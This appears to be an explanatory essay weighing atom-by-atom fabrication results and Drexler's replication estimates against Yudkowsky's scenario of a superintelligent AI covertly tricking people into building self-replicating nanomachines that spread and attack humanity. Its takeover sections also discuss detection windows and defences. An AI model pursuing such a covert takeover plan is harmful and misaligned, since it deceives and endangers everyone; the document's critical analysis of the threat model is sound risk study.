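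A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) normally moves a sharp tip over a flat sample and measures the small current between them. The Ottawa team reverses this arrangement, using a method that Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) described in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Tall molecules are scattered across a flat surface, and a silicon chip with a flat end moves above them. Each molecule acts both as a tip that images the chip and as a tool that can react with it. The structure grows on the chip.

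The tool molecule is a small carbon cage with one germanium atom, which holds a pair of carbon atoms. Three legs fix the cage to the surface, and an iodine atom caps the carbon pair until the operator needs it. The chip has a coat of hydrogen, which keeps it from reacting in the wrong places. Everything happens at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. To place one pair, the operator

1. removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms;
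2. raises the voltage to knock the iodine off a tool;
3. lines up the tool with the two silicon atoms and turns the voltage off, so that only mechanical force can drive the reaction;
4. moves the chip and the tool together and apart again, going 50 picometres (about a third of the length of a carbon-carbon bond) closer each time, and takes an image after each step until the image shows that the carbon has moved;
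5. checks the result with a fresh tool.

Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure that nobody had reported on silicon before. To measure reliability, they counted the outcomes of four successive steps that end with two such chains side by side:

| Step | Successes | Yield |
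|---|---|---|
| Place a first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

For this tool and this surface, the result answers the "sticky fingers" objection. It is also a reason to be cautious about relying on calculations. The team estimates that the germanium-carbon bond that has to break (5.200 electronvolts) is about as strong as the silicon-carbon bond that has to hold (5.139), which gives little reason to expect the tool to let go as consistently as it does.

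The team has not built diamond or put carbon on diamond, so that part of titotal's assessment still stands. The products are short chains and pairs that lie across grooves in the silicon, which are far from a stiff machine part. Each pair also uses up a tool molecule that chemists made by ordinary means. Drexler's machines would have to work at room temperature, where atoms have about 75 times as much thermal energy as at 4 kelvin.

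Reliability falls even further short of Drexler's assumptions. Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed, or about one in 15, nine of them because the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the chip instead of depositing its carbon. If the steps are independent, all four succeed about 70% of the time. At 93% success per pair, a pattern of 100 pairs would come out perfect about once in a thousand tries. Drexler allowed his minimal assembler one error in 10⁸ operations, a rate about seven million times lower than the team's.

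### Why microscopes are so slow

Cowie and colleagues report yields but not speeds. A group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has timed a simpler task. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to push carbon monoxide molecules across copper with an STM tip at 9.7 kelvin. One model locates the molecules in an image. Another sets the voltage, current and speed of the next push, and was trained with rewards for moving molecules closer to their targets. The system arranged 37 molecules in a lattice that makes the electrons at the copper surface behave like those in graphene.

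The run took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which carries the US Department of Energy's account. That is about 1.5 molecules per hour and 24 attempts per molecule, and a person still sometimes had to repair the tip. A device that performs a million operations per second would be 2.4 billion times faster. Pushing molecules along a surface is also easier than mechanosynthesis, because the tip doesn't have to build anything with them.

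The gap is enormous, but it doesn't limit Drexler's arm. Rintamaki suggested that an assembler's arm could place atoms no faster than a scanning probe microscope does. Friedenbach replied that such microscopes are slow because they move their tips with large piezoelectric crystals, which change shape under a voltage. A nanoscale arm wouldn't have this problem. By the scaling rule from Drexler's first estimate, if a scanner one centimetre across can make ten strokes per second, an arm 100 nanometres long could make a million.

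Rintamaki reaches a similar figure from existing hardware. The smallest vibrating probes in atomic force microscopes, which measure the force between probe and surface instead of a current, oscillate hundreds of millions of times per second. If each operation takes a hundred oscillations, a million operations per second looks reasonable. One of his correspondents cautions that these probes move this fast only up and down, and that sideways motion tends to be much slower.

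Imaging adds to the delay caused by size. The Oak Ridge system takes a new image after every push, and the Ottawa team takes one after every 50 picometres of approach. The stations in Drexler's mills would save that time by repeating a fixed motion without imaging, which works only if the reactions almost never fail. At one failure in 15, nearly every part would contain a fault, so the machines would have to check the results, which takes extra strokes.

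Slower arms would delay Drexler's single-arm replicator more than his factory, which can add arms to compensate. If the replicator's arm were 100 times slower, copying would take 28 hours instead of 17 minutes. A factory making a kilogram an hour would need about 3 grams of arms if each performed a million operations per second, and about 300 grams if each performed 10,000. At that slower speed, a one-kilogram factory could still make a kilogram in roughly an hour, provided that the rest of its machinery fitted into the remaining 700 grams.

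## The argument from fast replication to fast AI takeover

A factory can make up for slow arms by adding more of them, but it still needs someone to supply feedstock, power and cooling. The machines in Yudkowsky's best-known takeover scenario have no supplier. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since about 2000, uses the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022) as his usual example of how a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity. The AI gets people to make some simple molecular machines from biological materials without knowing what they are making. These build more capable machines, which, in a passage titotal quotes, "replicate with solar power and atmospheric CHON" (carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen). They spread around the world and then attack without warning.

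The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Such machines are physically possible.
2. A superintelligent AI could design them with few experiments.
3. It could get the first ones built before anyone noticed.
4. The machines would multiply quickly on sunlight and air.
5. Humans could not respond in time.

Drexler's figures are mainly relevant to the claim that the machines would multiply quickly. Yudkowsky writes that nanotechnology has had "pretty detailed analysis of what definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds", meaning that the real capability would be at least this good. In 2008 he judged the assumptions in *Nanosystems* properly conservative, except the assumption that failures are easy to detect, which Rintamaki also criticises.

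However, Drexler's figures are lower bounds for a factory and a minimal assembler that both depend on outside supplies. daviddarling.info's *gray goo* notes that a tabletop factory would be inert if someone unplugged it. A free-living machine, by contrast, has to carry its own instructions, collect its own energy, extract carbon from the air and survive the weather. The equipment for these tasks adds mass that the machine must also copy.

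Yudkowsky's more cautious 2008 argument was about rival groups racing to develop nanotechnology. He thought that replicators alone would not let anyone take over the world, because their owner would still have to design weapons or some other means of control. He also pointed out that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 50% of its own parts, then 90%, then 99%, while competitors made similar progress. He was willing to believe that nobody would gain a sudden advantage, but he worried that a group that no longer needed outside suppliers could turn a small lead in design into a large lead in equipment within days. In the 2022 version, a superintelligence provides the designs, so the argument depends much more on how good a designer it is.

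### How much the doubling time matters

Steady exponential growth takes

total time = doubling time × log₂(final mass ÷ starting mass)

To produce a million tonnes of machinery, the AI would need about 91 doublings if it started with Drexler's minimal assembler, which has a mass of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ kilograms. It would need 30 doublings if it started with a one-kilogram factory, and 20 if it started with a tonne of machinery.

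| Doubling time | From one minimal assembler | From a 1 kg factory | From the first tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 25 hours | 8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 4 days | 30 hours | 20 hours |
| 10⁵ seconds (28 hours) | 15 weeks | 5 weeks | 23 days |
| 1 week | 21 months | 7 months | 20 weeks |

The million-tonne target is arbitrary but hardly affects the result. Starting from a single assembler, a target a thousand times larger adds ten doublings, which lengthens the total time by about 11%. The doubling time matters much more, since the total time is proportional to it.

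Whether a slower doubling time would give people enough time to respond depends partly on how long the other steps take. If the AI needs two years to design and build the first machine, raising the doubling time from 1,000 seconds to 10⁵ seconds lengthens the whole project by only about 14%. But people are more likely to notice a tonne of machinery than a single assembler, and from that point the slower doubling time gives them 23 days to respond instead of about six hours.

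### Sunlight, carbon and scarce elements

The table assumes that every machine always has enough energy and raw material. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated when that assumption would fail. ("Ecophagy" is his word for replicators consuming the living environment.) One of his cases is airborne dust that runs on sunlight and is made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which is very close to Yudkowsky's scenario.

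A particle collects sunlight in proportion to its cross-section, but the energy needed to copy it is proportional to its volume, so its replication time is proportional to its radius. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machinery takes 100 megajoules, and that solar collectors with 10% efficiency cover half the surface. A particle with a radius of one micrometre then needs 11,000 to 53,000 seconds per copy, depending on the sunlight. Collecting enough carbon dioxide takes about 12,300 seconds. Smaller particles replicate faster, but they also need a shield against ultraviolet light, and Freitas chooses a radius of 275 nanometres and a replication time of 2,750 seconds. Starting from one particle, the dust would block out the sun in 2.0 days. Yudkowsky cited this result in 2008 and called its assumptions highly conservative.

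The two-day estimate looks optimistic. Freitas's growth formula assumes that each part of an unfinished machine starts work as soon as it is complete. He says it would usually be better to finish the machine first, in which case the growth takes 91 doublings, or 2.9 days. His energy formula also gives longer replication times for a particle of this size, from about 3,700 seconds in strong sun to 14,700 in weak sun. At those rates, the 91 doublings would take 4 to 15 days of continuous daylight. If each particle gets eight useful hours of sun a day, the total is between 12 days and six and a half weeks.

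Better engineering could save much of this time. Collectors that were 30% efficient would triple the energy supply. Less wasteful chemistry could cut the energy needed by at most a factor of three, because turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram. The supply of carbon would then limit replication to about 3,400 seconds per copy, or three and a half days in all, unless the particles could also compress the air they take in.

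In this scenario, Drexler's figure of a million operations per second could be a hundred times too high without changing the timetable much. A 275-nanometre particle contains roughly 9 billion atoms, and three arms that each place a million atoms per second could assemble it in 2,750 seconds. If the arms were a hundred times slower, the particle would need about 300 of them to be assembled in the same time. At 10 million atoms per arm, they would make up about a third of its mass, which might still be feasible. If the arms were a thousand times slower, the arms needed would outweigh the particle itself.

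The list of elements is a more serious problem. Of three Drexler-style machine parts that Freitas checked, one was 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen by weight, but the other two were only 37% and 30%. The rest was mostly silicon and sulphur, which are extremely scarce in air. Freitas thought a machine made almost entirely of those four elements would be very difficult but theoretically possible. Hal Finney, a programmer who discussed the paper on a futurist mailing list, doubted this, but wrote in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that if such a machine is possible, it is "an amazingly virulent threat".

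Replicators that eat plants and soil would have access to more of these elements, but could still run short. Freitas estimates that a shortage of sulphur alone could make replication up to 41 times slower. At 41,000 seconds per copy instead of 1,000, a single assembler and its copies would need six weeks to reach a total mass of a million tonnes. Living things face similar shortages. Algae already copy themselves using sunlight and carbon dioxide, but a lack of iron limits their growth in much of the open ocean.

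Crowding can also end exponential growth. Machines in the middle of a dense colony run out of material, so only those at the edge keep multiplying, and the colony's mass grows roughly as the cube of time. To keep doubling, the machines have to disperse. Freitas calculates that a wind of 10 metres per second would take about a month to spread them around the world from one place, although starting from many places removes this limit.

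### Heat and the time left to respond

Freitas's main estimate is that replicators would take around 20 months to convert the whole biosphere if they lost 100 megajoules per kilogram as waste heat and warmed the planet by no more than about 4°C. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that this assumes the replicators are trying to stay hidden until the end, which they could hardly do while consuming the biosphere. Freitas also gives a seven-month estimate that allows more warming. Finney noted that plants already lose only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and that if replicators lost 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would fall to about three weeks.

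Waste heat does little to protect against Yudkowsky's scenario, however, because a takeover doesn't require converting the biosphere. In Freitas's seven-month example, the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds and don't reach the heat limit until together they weigh 50 million tonnes, so a million tonnes of them would be far below it.

The same is true of dimming the sun. Freitas expected existing instruments to detect the dust once it blocked 1% of sunlight. That would leave about three and a half hours before it blocked nearly all sunlight, or five hours counting in doublings. A million tonnes of his 275-nanometre particles would block only about 0.3%. Dust counters could detect the particles much earlier, but only if someone had developed counters that could tell them from ordinary dust.

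Noticing the machines is also not enough to stop them. Freitas proposes having defensive machines ready in advance. To stop a population from growing, he requires that

mass of defenders ÷ mass of replicators ≥ time to find and disable one replicator ÷ replication time

If disabling a replicator takes 100 seconds, the defenders need a tenth of the replicators' mass when replication takes 1,000 seconds, but less than 0.02% when it takes a week. So if the defenders exist, the claim that humans couldn't respond depends heavily on the replication time.

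Finney thought Freitas's defences wouldn't exist in time. Some of them involve machines that inspect nearly every plant and animal cell on Earth, which would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Yudkowsky (2000) agreed and added that hostile machines would hide from the defenders instead of waiting to be collected.

Yudkowsky also objected to the ultraviolet shield. Freitas assumes that a single broken bond disables a machine. Yudkowsky argued that this assumption is cautious when showing that the machine could work, but incautious when setting an upper limit on its speed. His logic is right, but the effect is modest. Without any shield, Freitas's particle would be 59 nanometres in radius, so by the same scaling it would copy itself less than five times as fast.

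In the same message, Yudkowsky predicted that conventional weapons made with nanotechnology would come well before microscopic ones. If so, an AI would not need free-living dust. A group of factories supplied with raw materials could double much as Drexler described, and the shortage of sulphur in the air would not matter. But factories need buildings, power and deliveries, so they would be much harder to hide.

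### Whether an AI could design the machines with few experiments

Even the slower growth times are short compared with the decades people have already spent trying to build the first machine. In 2023, titotal guessed that a Drexler-style nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the pace of research then, if it was possible at all. Earlier forecasts were far too optimistic. Yudkowsky himself guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

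titotal expected advanced AI to speed up the work, but not spectacularly, because experiments would be the bottleneck. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what went wrong last time. Simulations can't replace this work, since nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for systems of useful size, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. An AI that relies on human laboratories has to work at their pace. It could build an automated laboratory instead, but this would also need human help and would probably take more than a few years.

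Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the real question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years. He argued that if a nanofactory is possible, a galactic civilisation of superintelligences could certainly build one in a million years. Nobody knows how much less effort would be enough, he said, so an estimate should span many orders of magnitude, and a million superintelligences could put in many orders of magnitude more effort than humanity has so far. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like system at about 50%, but said he had more or less made the number up.

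Much of the disagreement is about diamond. Kokotajlo thought there was an 80% chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible, while titotal put the chance at 10% or less. But Kokotajlo gave only about a 5% chance that the superintelligences would build one, since other materials are probably easier. If any material is allowed, both were at least 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than existing microbes is possible, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive.

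They also had different situations in mind. titotal was discussing an AI that works in secret, while Kokotajlo's superintelligences had "an obedient human nation of servants". Kokotajlo agreed that secrecy would make the task significantly harder, so his 50% estimate gives little support to the claim that an AI could get the first machines built before anyone noticed. An AI that already commands a nation also has much of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to give it.

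To illustrate titotal's bottleneck, suppose the project needs 60 years of work at the human rate, and 10% of that is experiments that can't be sped up or run in parallel. The project would then take at least six years, even if all the thinking were instantaneous. To finish in three years, the AI would have to cut these experiments to 5% of the 60 years. Nobody knows the true share, and a clever designer would try to shrink it by running many experiments at once.

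People who think that few experiments would be enough argue that the AI needs only one working design, and that it can avoid parts whose behaviour is hard to predict and build many variants in parallel. They can also point to progress in predicting how proteins fold. Yudkowsky's 2008 example of a fast takeover began with an AI that solves the protein folding problem, and he imagined that it might reach molecular nanotechnology about a week later. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the folded shapes of proteins with high accuracy, much sooner than many researchers had expected.

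But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of structures that experimenters had already measured, and no comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis. This matters because calculations can be wrong. In the Ottawa experiments, for example, the tool worked better than the team's calculations suggested. A superintelligence would presumably calculate better, but it would still have to find out which of its approximations fail for molecules that nobody has made.

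titotal's account of AI in research is now out of date. In 2023 its main benefit in titotal's own work was help with code and funding applications. AI agents have since become far more capable, especially at work that they can do entirely on a computer. Laboratory work has changed too. titotal mentioned the positioning of single atoms and molecules as something machine learning might help with, and the Oak Ridge system has now done this largely by itself, though very slowly. A smarter AI could choose better moves, but it would need faster instruments, or many more of them, to make more attempts. The Ottawa results also make the 60-year guess look less secure, because titotal made it when research on mechanosynthesis seemed to have stalled.

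### From diamondoid to "covalently bonded"

In a November 2023 comment on titotal's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now tried to talk about "covalently bonded" bacteria. He explained that the old word made people panic about "the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways for tetrahedral carbon lattices", in other words, about how to build diamond.

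The new phrase isn't very precise, because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. A protein is a covalently bonded chain held in its folded shape mostly by weaker forces. Yudkowsky meant that machines with strong bonds throughout would be tougher. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* answers that toughness depends on the kind of stress and the material's structure, and that some protein materials resist impact better than a large diamond crystal.

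Machines that aren't made of diamond are more plausible, but Drexler's figures apply less clearly to them. Another commenter on titotal's essay, Muireall, noted that the main advantage of diamondoid machinery is its stiffness, which should let it put each atom in the right place every time. Softer machines work more like cells, in which molecules drift into position, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the system needs ways to repair and recycle its parts. Such machines might still copy themselves in 20 minutes when well supplied, as bacteria do, but *Nanosystems* doesn't show that they could do it faster.

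An AI would also need more than fast replicators to survive its own takeover. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argues that if everyone suddenly died in a world like today's, the AI would probably not survive either. It would need replacements for the people who run the power stations and chip factories. Its machines would therefore have to meet Drexler's closure condition for a whole economy, making computers and power supplies as well as copies of themselves.

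Nanotechnology has since become less prominent in Yudkowsky's argument. Some readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, welcomed his no longer presenting exotic nanotechnology as the primary threat. The book's central claim is that a superintelligence would find some way to win, even if nobody can predict which. That claim could be true even if every replication time in *Nanosystems* were wrong.
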